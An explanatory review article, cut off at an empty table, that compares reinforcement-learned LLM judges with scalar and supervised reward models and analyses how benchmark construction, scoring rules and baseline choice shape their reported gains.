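# How much reinforcement-learned judges beat supervised and scalar reward models

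## Reward models, judges and the benchmarks that rank them

A reward model takes a prompt and one or more answers and estimates which answers people, or an answer key, would call good. Developers need these estimates because training a language model takes far more ratings than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known use, the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers, the reward model rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make highly rated answers more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one to keep.

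Some answers, such as sums and code with tests, need no reward model because a program can check them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish these rule-based rewards from model-based ones, which a developer fits to a finite set of labelled answers and then applies to unlabelled ones. In the simplest arrangement, the reward arrives once, at the end, and the policy maximizes the expected value of R(x, y), the rating of a complete answer y to a prompt x. Pan and colleagues point out that as training goes on, the policy moves further from the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Errors in R then do more harm, because the policy is optimizing R, which is only a stand-in for quality.

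For years the standard reward model returned only a number. Since 2025, several papers have used reinforcement learning to train language models that write out their reasoning before they judge, and have reported higher benchmark scores for these models than for the older kinds. The significance of the difference depends on which models are compared and how each benchmark scores their outputs.

### One preference pair, three kinds of model

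All the models compared here learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains in one sentence that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with the cat both alive and dead until someone looks. The wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is a little longer because it adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

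**Scalar reward models** read the prompt with a single answer and return a single number, r. To build one, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *RewardBench*, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach a linear layer with one output. The training signal comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, under which the chosen answer beats the rejected one with probability σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

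loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. A score of 4.48 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Liu and colleagues scored the cat answers with a scalar model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct answer got 4.48 and the longer wrong one got 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference of −0.18 gives the correct answer a 45.5% chance of winning and a loss of 0.787, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip. They also scored a wrong answer that leaves out the extra clause and differs from the correct one by a single word. It got 4.47, so the model scored the correct answer 0.01 higher, which gives it a 50.2% chance of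 winning.

**Supervised generative judges** keep the word-predicting layer. A pairwise judge reads the prompt with both answers and writes text that ends in a verdict, A or B; a pointwise judge reads one answer and writes a grade. The training is imitation: somebody supplies the text that the judge ought to have written, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of that text, summed over its tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes):

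loss = −Σ log p( token t | prompt, answers, earlier tokens )

The text to imitate may be only a verdict, but more often now it is reasoning written by a stronger model, which makes the procedure a form of distillation. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give a model such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a pair of answers with its label, ask it to justify the label, and append the label to the justification. For the cat pair, the target might read: "The experiment concerns superposition, but answer B refers to entanglement. B's extra clause does not correct the mistake, so A is better."

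Every token of that target carries the same weight in the loss, so the final letter counts no more than any token before it. A judge can therefore learn to reproduce the style of the reasoning well and still pick the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues added reinforcement learning because of a similar concern, that distilled judges overfit to patterns in the training text.

**Reinforcement-learned judges** take in the same things and put out the same things as supervised generative ones, but nobody supplies the reasoning. The judge writes its own, a short program extracts the verdict, and the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the label. In RM-R1 it is as plain as it could be:

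R = +1 if the verdict equals the label, −1 otherwise

The full objective also subtracts a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the judge close to the model that training started with. Most of RM-R1's other structure is in the prompt, which has the judge classify each item as "chat" or "reasoning", write weighted criteria before comparing chat answers, and solve a reasoning problem itself before deciding which solution is better.

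RM-R1 and most similar models are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of judgments for each pair. If five of eight judgments choose the correct answer, and rewards are +1 for correct and −1 for wrong, the group's mean is 0.25. Each correct judgment is then 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 1.25 below it. GRPO raises the probability of all the tokens in the above-average judgments and lowers it for the rest. It usually also divides the differences from the mean by the group's standard deviation, which makes rewards of 1 and 0 equivalent to +1 and −1. Because it uses the group mean, GRPO doesn't need the separate critic network that older algorithms train to predict the expected reward, an advantage that Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) mention in *J1*. If all eight judgments agree, rightly or wrongly, every difference from the mean is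 zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

Whitehouse and colleagues use the 1-and-0 reward, along with a variant that gives 1 only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. The variant addresses a weakness specific to pairwise judges, whose verdict may change when the two answers are swapped. They also use the same pairs to train a pointwise judge, which grades each answer on its own from 0 to 10 and gets a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher grade. This judge does the same job as a scalar reward model, but it writes out its reasoning before the grade.

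Models trained on the same pairs have not necessarily been trained on the same information. All three kinds receive a one-bit label for each pair, A or B. A distilled judge also receives several hundred words from a stronger model, and so do many reinforcement-learned judges, because they are trained by distillation first. The RM-R1 judges that start from ordinary instruction-tuned models train on 8,700 distilled examples before any reinforcement learning, whereas J1 starts from Meta's Llama models without that step.

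One round of reinforcement learning trains the judge against labels, and a separate round trains a policy against the finished judge. In the second round, a pairwise verdict must still be converted into a number, such as an answer's win rate against other answers to the same prompt.

### Where the test pairs come from

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in March 2024 as the first general benchmark for reward models. They drew its 2,985 pairs largely from older evaluation sets, with human checks on the labels. The Chat section (358 pairs) compares answers from strong and weak chatbots. Chat Hard (456) relies mostly on LLMBar, a set of trick pairs in which the rejected answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. In Safety (740), the chosen answer refuses dangerous requests and properly answers those that only sound dangerous. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct mathematical solutions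 and working code with faulty versions. Random guessing scores 50%. The overall score averages sections rather than individual pairs, and Reasoning weights mathematics and code equally, so one Chat pair affects the total about five and a half times as much as one code pair. The original score also includes, at half weight, a fifth section of some 17,200 pairs from older preference data, though Whitehouse and colleagues describe the benchmark as having only the other four.

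RM-Bench tests whether reward models judge content rather than style. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, wrote most of the chosen and rejected answers, so a reward model can rarely tell them apart by authorship (the harmful answers in the safety part come from an uncensored Llama model). For the chat part, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt to insert factual errors, which human annotators confirmed. For mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong solution, which they checked with reference answers and unit tests. Every answer has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Comparing each chosen version with each rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "easy" (the correct answer has the fancier style), three "normal" (the styles match) and three "hard" (the wrong answer has the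 fancier style). Random guessing would score 50% at each level. A model that always preferred the fancier style, and guessed when styles matched, would score 100%, 50% and 0%, which also averages to 50%. Scalar models had some of this weakness in 2024. Liu and colleagues measured Skywork-Reward, then among the best, at 46.6% under style interference.

Reported sizes for RM-Bench differ. Its breakdown by domain lists 129 chat, 441 safety, 529 mathematics and 228 code prompts, 1,327 in all, although the text of the same paper gives 183 for chat. *AdaJudge* (2026), a later reward-modeling paper, gives 1.33k instances with nine comparisons each, which agrees with the breakdown. J1 lists "4K samples", which would fit three pairs per prompt (3,981) but not the number of prompts or the full set of nine comparisons per prompt (11,943).

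Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built JudgeBench so that its labels would depend on correctness rather than preference. They took hard questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge), LiveBench (reasoning and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming), sampled several GPT-4o answers to each, and kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair contains one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The main set has 350 pairs: 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. They built another 270 pairs the same way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

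The way JudgeBench is built puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage when it judges them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of its own. Tan and colleagues also had models solve the underlying problems, and their overall accuracy was similar to their accuracy as judges. GPT-4o scored 54.6% at solving and 56.6% at judging, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. JudgeBench therefore seems to measure largely whether the judge could have answered the question itself, which should favor models that work through the problem before giving a verdict.

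Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts with quite different labels. For PPE Preference, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. Accuracy excludes ties, which probably explains why J1 counts only 10.2K pairs. Chance is 50%, but the practical range is narrower. On the English prompts, NaiveVerbosityModel, a deliberately crude baseline that evidently rewards length, matches the voters' choices 61.3% of the time. The best entry in the original tables, an ensemble of prompted language models, matches them 68.2% of the time.

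PPE Correctness scores judges against answer keys instead of votes. Frick and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval (instruction following), and sampled 32 answers per question from one of four models. They mostly dropped questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. For judges that compare two answers at a time, they sampled five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer, so the 12.7K "samples" in J1 are pairs, not prompts. Chance is again 50%, but here the length baseline scores only 46%.

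*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) takes its labels from a language model, GPT-4. Its prompts come mainly from WildChat, a corpus of real conversations with chatbots, and cover 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Fourteen models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 graded each answer on a five-point scale against criteria it had written for that prompt. The benchmark contains over 18,000 pairs of answers whose grades differ, but by less than 2.5 points. The paper reports 3,197 prompts in total, but its separate figures for helpfulness and harmlessness, 2,134 and 1,021, add up to 3,155. In a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A model that matched human judgment perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on roughly a quarter of the pairs, and one that shared GPT-4's preferences might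 look better than it is.

RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, offers one good answer among four, so chance accuracy falls to 25%. Its breakdown adds up to 1,865 prompts, although the text also mentions 1,876: 475 on factuality, 160 on precise instructions such as avoiding a given letter, 183 on mathematics, 450 on safety, 495 on focus (staying with the question) and 102 on ties. About 70% are previously unreleased human prompts, which guards against the overlap with training data found in some older benchmarks. Factuality labels require agreement between two language models, programs check the precise instructions, majority voting with manual verification determines the mathematics labels, and GPT-4o applies a rubric for safety. In the focus domain, the rejected answers respond to a slightly altered prompt. Each question in the ties domain has several right answers, such as any color of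 the rainbow. All of them must outscore all the wrong ones, with extra credit if the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

### How verdicts become scores

Single-order accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model judges correctly when it sees each pair once. Position-consistent accuracy requires two runs per pair, with the answers swapped for the second run, and counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the better answer both times. JudgeBench uses position-consistent accuracy but also counts a pair as correct if one run gives the right verdict and the other gives a tie.

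A judge that guesses at random each time has a single-order accuracy of 50%. Its position-consistent accuracy is 25%, because it must guess correctly in both orders (½ × ½ = ¼). A judge that always picks the first answer also has a single-order accuracy of about 50%, but its position-consistent accuracy is 0%. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the order doesn't change which answer scores higher. Its accuracy is therefore the same under both measures, and a scalar model with random scores gets 50% on each.

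Tan and colleagues report that all their fine-tuned judges except Skywork's fall well below "the random baseline" of 50%. Several of those judges score about 35%, which is above what coin flips would earn under the paper's rule. The rule also affects comparisons between judges and scalar models. Leaving ties aside, a judge's accuracy averaged over the two orders equals its position-consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted as a judge, scored 40.9% on JudgeBench, so its average single-order accuracy could lie anywhere from 40.9% to 70.4%. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, built on the same base, scored 62.3%. Inconsistency is a defect in a judge and is fair to penalize, but the 21-point gap does not show how much comes from failing to recognize the better answer and how much from sensitivity to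 order.

Whitehouse and colleagues follow what they call prior practice and report single-order accuracy for RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, but position-consistent accuracy for JudgeBench. A judge is therefore penalized for order effects only on JudgeBench.

| Benchmark | Items | Rule | Coin-flipping judge | Random scalar scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | single-order | 50% | 50% |
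| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | single-order | 50% | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | position-consistent | 25% | 50% |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs, ties included | single-order | 50% | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, five pairs each | single-order | 50% | 50% |
| RMB, pairs | over 18,000 pairs | pairwise accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| RMB, best-of-N | one winner, two or more losers | winner beats every loser | 25% or less | 33% or less |
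| RewardBench 2 (without ties) | 1,763 prompts, four answers each | best of four | 25% | 25% |

Best-of-N accuracy measures whether a model finds the best answer in a larger set. In RMB, an item counts as correct only if the designated winner beats every loser on its list. With two losers, a judge that picks at random in each comparison succeeds 25% of the time, while random scalar scores put the winner on top a third of the time. With three losers, the rates are 12.5% and 25%. Scalar scores always form a consistent ranking, which separate pairwise verdicts may not. This may partly explain why, in Zhou and colleagues' results, accuracy fell more for generative models than for scalar ones when the test changed from pairs to lists.

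Frick and colleagues plot how often a reward model's top pick among K sampled answers is correct, for each K from 1 to 32. A scalar model needs 32 scores for the longest list, while a pairwise judge comparing every pair would need 496 verdicts, so the paper gives judges only the pairwise task. On RewardBench 2, a generative judge can either choose among the four answers at once or grade them one by one. Malik and colleagues try both and report the better result, which gives generative judges a choice of settings that scalar models do not get.

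A generative judge sampled with some randomness can give different verdicts on the same item, so voting@k samples k judgments and takes the majority verdict or adds up the grades. If each judgment of a pair has a 0.6 probability of being right, a majority of three independent judgments has a 0.648 probability; if each has a 0.4 probability, the majority has only 0.352. Voting therefore helps on pairs that the judge usually gets right and hurts on the others. In J1's results, 32 votes raised the overall PPE score of the 8-billion-parameter judge from 59.8% to 61.3% and that of the 70-billion-parameter judge from 69.6% to 70.4%. For DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 32 samples with a second model guiding the vote raised the score from 62.2% to 65.2%. A scalar model returns the same number on every run, so a table that lists a voting@32 score next to a scalar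 model's score compares 32 written judgments per pair with a single reading of each answer.

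## The gains that the papers report

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how judge training moved from prompting to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model to favor the better of two finished outputs), and then to reinforcement learning on verdicts that a program can check. Five papers from 2025 use this kind of reinforcement learning, and each reports that its judge beats well-known rivals. Three of them also give an average score that can be compared with a strong scalar model's, and their judges lead by 1.3 to 2.7 points. For most of the judges, the gains come from mathematics and other questions with a checkable answer.

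### Five recipes and their claims

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built the judge DeepSeek-GRM-27B from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The judge reads a prompt with any number of answers, writes principles suited to that prompt, critiques the answers against those principles and grades each one from 1 to 10. They first trained it to imitate sampled critiques whose grades agreed with the labels, then applied GRPO with a reward of +1 when the best answer got the highest grade and −1 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues put the data at 1.27 million examples for the supervised stage and 237,000 for the reinforcement learning.

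DeepSeek-GRM averages 69.9 over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE. The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, which averages 68.6. The same team trained this scalar model from the same base on all the compatible data. GPT-4o, prompted without further training, averages 71.3. The paper's claim to the best overall result therefore depends on a voting procedure, which raises DeepSeek-GRM's average to 72.8.

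In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) skipped the supervised stage and applied GRPO directly to two small models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the training set of an older judge, JudgeLM, which contains 100,000 pairs of answers graded by GPT-4. JudgeLRM reasons and then grades both answers. Its reward has more parts than the others and a maximum of 4.2 points: 2 for ranking the answers as GPT-4 did (−1.5 for failing to), up to 1 for grades close to GPT-4's, 0.2 for a gap between the two grades at least as wide as GPT-4's, and up to 1 for correct formatting.

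According to the abstract, JudgeLRM-7B beats DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, by 2.79% in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. This comparison uses PandaLM, a test set of about 1,000 pairs with human labels. In the paper's results table, the F1 scores are 75.05 for JudgeLRM and 72.48 for R1, a difference of 2.57 points, and R1 agrees with the human labels slightly more often (78.67% to 78.28%). On JudgeLM's test set, which GPT-4 labeled, JudgeLRM-7B has the best F1 in the table, but two older supervised judges, JudgeLM-13B and JudgeLM-33B, agree with the labels more often.

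These results did not carry over to other benchmarks. Chen, Li and colleagues, who built RM-R1, report 75.2 for JudgeLRM on RewardBench, and its average over their three benchmarks is the lowest in their main table. DeepSeek-R1, which JudgeLRM narrowly beats on PandaLM, scores roughly 85 to 91 on RewardBench, depending on the source. JudgeLRM does worst on the harder sections, scoring 56.4% on Chat Hard and 73.6% on Reasoning, compared with 92.9% on Chat. The kind of pair it was trained on may explain this. One pair in the JudgeLRM paper is easy to judge because it sets a rambling, repetitive paragraph about American history against a list of dated events. JudgeLRM's small size is a less likely explanation, since the 7B version of RM-R1, from the same Qwen family, scores 85.2.

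RM-R1 has two groups of models. The first starts from Qwen2.5-Instruct models and trains them on the 8,700 distilled examples before reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted those examples but got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong, so o3 rewrote the incorrect ones after being given the right answers. The second group starts from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples from R1, so it goes straight to reinforcement learning. About two thirds of RM-R1's training pairs concern mathematics, code or other reasoning.

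The best RM-R1 model, a 32B one from the DeepSeek line, averages 81.5 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. Chen, Li and colleagues say that their models outperform INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model, and GPT-4o "by up to 4.9%". That figure matches the relative gain over GPT-4o, which averages 77.7, a difference of 3.8 points. INF-ORM averages 78.8, which is 2.7 points behind the best RM-R1 model.

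J1 uses the least data of the five, 22,000 pairs, and no human preference labels. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a language model distorted the instruction and answered the distorted version, and that answer became the rejected one. The other 5,000 prompts come from MATH, with a wrong solution as the rejected answer. Both orders of each pair appear in the same training batch. Trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, J1 scored 69.6 on PPE, the mean of its Preference and Correctness parts.

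J1's larger model scores 69.6. EvalPlanner-Llama-70B, which was trained on the same pairs with DPO, scores 67.9, and the scalar DeepSeek-BTRM-27B scores 67.5. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which is less than half the size of J1's larger model, scores 62.2, or 7.4 points lower. The paper's text gives this gap as 7.1 points because it misquotes J1's score as 69.3. J1's 8B version scores 59.8, a little below ArmoRM-8B, a scalar model of the same size that scores 60.9.

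*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), or RRM, also starts from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models and uses GRPO, with a reward of ±1, to train them to choose between two answers, with no ties. It has by far the largest set of pairs for reinforcement learning, about 420,000. Of these, 80,000 are the Skywork-Reward preference pairs, 160,000 are built on prompts from Tülu 3, an open training collection, and 180,000 pair a right solution with a wrong one for questions with known answers. The 32B model's training mixture draws most heavily on the Skywork pairs.

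RRM-32B reportedly has the best accuracy on three parts of PPE Correctness (MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA), averaging 80.7 against 78.2 for J1-70B with 32 votes. On RewardBench it scores 91.2, 3.1 points below the scalar Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. On PandaLM it beats the same Skywork model, with an F1 of 79.0 against 76.4. Both PandaLM scores are above the 75.05 reported for JudgeLRM-7B, even though PandaLM was used in JudgeLRM's own evaluation, but the two papers may have treated ties differently.

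### The scores side by side

Each judge in this table gave one judgment per item, without voting. JudgeLRM's scores come from the RM-R1 paper. A dash means that these papers give no comparable score for that benchmark.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | RL judge | 86.0 | – | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | – |
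| JudgeLRM | RL judge | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 | – | – | – |
| RM-R1-32B (Qwen-Instruct) | RL judge | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | – | – | – |
| RM-R1-32B (DeepSeek-distilled) | RL judge | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| J1-8B | RL judge | 85.7 | 73.4 | – | 60.3 | 59.2 | 42.0 |
| J1-70B | RL judge | 93.3 | 82.7 | – | 66.3 | 72.9 | 60.0 |
| RRM-32B | RL judge | 91.2 | – | – | – | 80.7 (three of five parts) | – |
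| ArmoRM-8B | scalar | 90.4 | 67.7 | 64.6 | 60.6 | 61.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | scalar | 81.7 | – | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 | – |
| INF-ORM-70B | scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 67.1 | 57.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted | 90.6 | 88.6 | – | 68.0 | 76.5 | 68.9 |

Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. J1 lists DeepSeek-R1 at 90.6 on RewardBench, while *Reward Reasoning Model* lists it at 84.9. That gap is larger than several of the margins that the papers claim.

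Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1 does better than R1 on "non-verifiable tasks", those without an answer key. J1 does score higher on the Chat Hard and Safety sections of RewardBench, but R1 leads by 68.0 to 66.3 on PPE Preference, which is based on human votes.

### Where the gains lie

The best RM-R1 model has a higher average than INF-ORM, a scalar model, only because of RM-Bench, where it is 13.0 points ahead. It is 4.2 points behind on RewardBench and 0.7 behind on RMB. The 32B RM-R1 model from the Qwen-Instruct line has more even results against INF-ORM (3.7 behind on RewardBench, 2.5 ahead on RMB and 8.2 ahead on RM-Bench), and its average of 81.2 is almost as high as the best model's.

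On RM-Bench, RM-R1's lead is 26.2 points in mathematics (91.8 to 65.6), 17.3 in code, 7.9 in chat and 0.6 in safety. The benchmark weights these four domains equally, so mathematics accounts for half of the 13-point overall lead and code for another third. Gemini-1.5-Pro, the best earlier entry in mathematics, is 17.9 points behind RM-R1 in that domain. The larger gains in mathematics and code fit RM-R1's training data and its method, in which the judge solves a reasoning problem before comparing the two solutions.

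RM-Bench's difficulty levels also show where RM-R1's 13-point lead comes from. When the correct answer has the fancier style, INF-ORM is ahead by 2.3 points. When the styles match, RM-R1 leads by 9.3, and when the wrong answer has the fancier style, it leads by 31.9 (76.7 to 44.8). So a large part of the advantage is resistance to length and formatting. Reasoning probably helps with that, since a judge that has worked out its own solution needs surface cues less, but these figures can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training pairs. Better pairs might teach a scalar model some of the same resistance.

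Results on PPE are also mixed, with J1-70B scoring 6.2 points higher than DeepSeek-BTRM-27B on Correctness but 2.0 points lower on Preference. Within Correctness, J1-70B leads by 12.8 points on MATH, 10.2 on MMLU-Pro and 9.1 on GPQA. It leads by only 1.3 on the instruction-following questions of IFEval and trails by 2.8 on the programming problems of MBPP-Plus.

Much of J1's score comes from its base model. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted as a judge without further training, gets 65.7 on PPE Correctness, one point less than the scalar model. J1's training adds 7.2 points. On PPE Preference it adds only 0.4, from 65.9 to 66.3, so at this size reinforcement learning barely improved agreement with human voters. The 8B model started much lower and gained 4.5 points on Correctness and 3.9 on Preference.

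RRM reports the widest gap of all, in mathematics. In a best-of-32 test on MATH, the answers RRM-32B picked were right 89.8% of the time, against 56.3% for the scalar Skywork model, a gap of 33.5 points. The gap was 17.1 points on GPQA and 14.3 on MMLU-Pro. But Skywork is a weak baseline here. An earlier version scores 46.2% on PPE's pairwise MATH test, which is worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-BTRM-27B scores 73.2%.

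The order reverses on RewardBench, where the scalar models beat the reasoning judges, mainly because of the Chat Hard section. RRM-32B is 8.8 points behind Skywork in that section, and the best RM-R1 model is 10.7 behind INF-ORM. The scalar models also do well in the Reasoning section, where INF-ORM scores 99.1 to RM-R1's 96.8 and Skywork is within 0.2 points of RRM. The reasoning judges' advantage in mathematics therefore depends on the test. It is large on RM-Bench and PPE but absent from RewardBench's Reasoning section, where every strong model is already near the maximum score.

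J1-70B is the exception on Chat Hard, where it scores 90.1, close to INF-ORM's 91.0. Its training data may be the reason, because the rejected answer in each of J1's WildChat pairs responds to a distorted version of the instruction, and Chat Hard uses nearly the same method. EvalPlanner-Llama-70B, trained on the same pairs with DPO instead of GRPO, scores 89.5.

DeepSeek-GRM is an exception to the general pattern. It beats its scalar counterpart, BTRM, by 11.1 points on RMB and 4.3 on RewardBench, but trails it by 3.6 on PPE Preference and 6.9 on PPE Correctness. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scalar baselines do better on verifiable tasks than any generative model they compared. They argue that DeepSeek-GRM performs more evenly across domains, and the scores partly support this, since BTRM's 57.9 on RMB is very low.

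In the same paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 300 RewardBench items. It did worse than a 236B judge trained with only their supervised stage, and they concluded that long chains of thought could not significantly improve a general-purpose reward model. Later results suggest that long reasoning does help, at least on tasks that resemble mathematics. In J1's table, R1 scores 76.5 on PPE Correctness, compared with 59.8 for DeepSeek-GRM, and both RM-R1 and RRM become more accurate when they are allowed to reason for longer.

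Outside DeepSeek's own comparison, results on RMB give little evidence that reinforcement-learned judges are better. GPT-4o scores 73.8, higher than any RM-R1 model, though GPT-4's labels may favor it. On the helpfulness half of RMB, Eurus-RM-7b, a scalar model, beats the best RM-R1 model in both formats, 81.8% to 79.1% on pairs and 67.9% to 63.6% on best-of-N. RM-R1 offsets this deficit with higher scores on harmlessness.

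On PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human votes, no reinforcement-learned judge in the table matches the 68.3 of DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar reward model. J1-70B and DeepSeek-GRM score below that even with 32 samples.

### What extra votes add

For pairwise judges, voting adds about a point. Sixteen votes raise RRM-32B from 91.2 to 91.9 on RewardBench, and five votes raise its PPE average from 80.7 to 81.7, similar to J1's gains from 32 votes. The smaller RRM-7B gains 2.6 points on RewardBench. When RRM-32B picks the best of 32 answers, five votes per comparison raise its score by 2.3 points, from 77.4 to 79.7. A knockout tournament among 32 answers takes 31 comparisons, so using five votes for each requires 155 written judgments per question, compared with 32 scores from a scalar model.

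DeepSeek-GRM's reported gain from voting depends on the baseline. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that taking 32 votes adds 3.1 points, or 4.9 when a second model guides the vote. Both gains are relative to 67.9, the score of a single judgment sampled with some randomness. The judge's ordinary score, when it chooses the most probable token at every step, is 69.9. Relative to that score, voting adds 1.1 points and guided voting adds 2.9.

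The guide is itself a scalar reward model, also trained from Gemma-2-27B, that predicts whether a critique reached the right result. In the best setting, it keeps the top 16 of 32 critiques and adds up their grades. Keeping only the top critique gives 71.5, compared with 71.0 from adding up all 32, so the scalar guide contributes more than the extra votes do. With guided voting, DeepSeek-GRM beats its scalar counterpart by 8.7 points on RewardBench but still trails it by 3.5 on PPE Correctness.

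Pointwise judges gain far more from averaging. The pointwise J1-70B goes from 57.8 to 70.0 on PPE when it averages 32 grades per answer, slightly above the pairwise version's single-judgment score. Much of this gain comes from breaking ties. When the judge grades each answer only once, it gives both answers the same grade on 13.7% of PPE Correctness pairs, and a tie earns no credit. Breaking those ties at random would raise accuracy from 65.0% to about 71.9% without any better judgment. Averaging raises it to 74.8%, so roughly 7 of the 9.8 points could come from breaking ties. The rest is a real improvement. On MBPP-Plus, averaging takes the judge from 60.7% to 81.9%, well above the scalar model that beats pairwise J1 there.

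### The judges of 2026

The 2025 judges have since become baselines for newer work. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares its own judges with RM-R1 and others, and aims to improve the judges' reasoning as well as their verdicts. It reports improvements of more than 7% on JudgeBench for both of its models. It also reports that judges trained without a reward for the final outcome can reach verdicts that contradict their own reasoning.

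That paper lists the best RM-R1 model at 78.8 on JudgeBench, far above the 60.0 that Whitehouse and colleagues report for J1-70B. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because the 78.8 is a plain mean of four category scores, while J1's figure is position-consistent accuracy over all the pairs. When the answers in each pair are shown in only one order, J1-70B gets 68.9% or 72.6%, depending on the order, which would still leave RM-R1 ahead. Either way, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes JudgeBench as a test on which top reward models achieve only about 64%, a figure that was already out of date when the paper appeared.

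It is harder to tell whether the newest judges keep the domain pattern, because the benchmarks they share with their predecessors favor it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* ranks models by their average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Mathematics and code make up half of the RM-Bench score, and every JudgeBench label depends on correctness, so a judge could rank higher without agreeing any better with human voters. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses the same three benchmarks as RM-R1, which makes the results easy to compare, but RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM on those benchmarks came entirely from RM-Bench.

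Some of the 2026 work tries to limit how much written reasoning judges use. *Reason Only When Needed* uses the model's internal uncertainty to decide when to reason, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines scalar and generative reward models in one system. RM-R1's results give this approach some support, because on RM-Bench the judge that reasons about every pair scores 26 points higher than the scalar model in mathematics but less than one point higher in safety.

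## Which baselines the papers chose, and how strong they were

RM-R1's 26-point lead in mathematics is over one model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which came out in 2024. Most of the scalar models in the papers' comparison tables date from that year. Few of the tables include a scalar model trained on the same data as the judge, or a reasoning model not trained as a judge. The papers copied many of the scores from earlier work, and other measurements of the same models differ from those scores by as much as 13 points. Using the other measurements shrinks several of the reported leads and reverses one, although RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM barely shrinks.

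### The rivals in each table

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released eight scalar models in July and scored many older reward models alongside them. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presented BR-RM in October, a reinforcement-learned judge from Nvidia that first picks the most important criteria for a pair of answers and then rereads both against those criteria.

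| Judge | Scalar rivals | Other trained judges | Prompted models | Who ran the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
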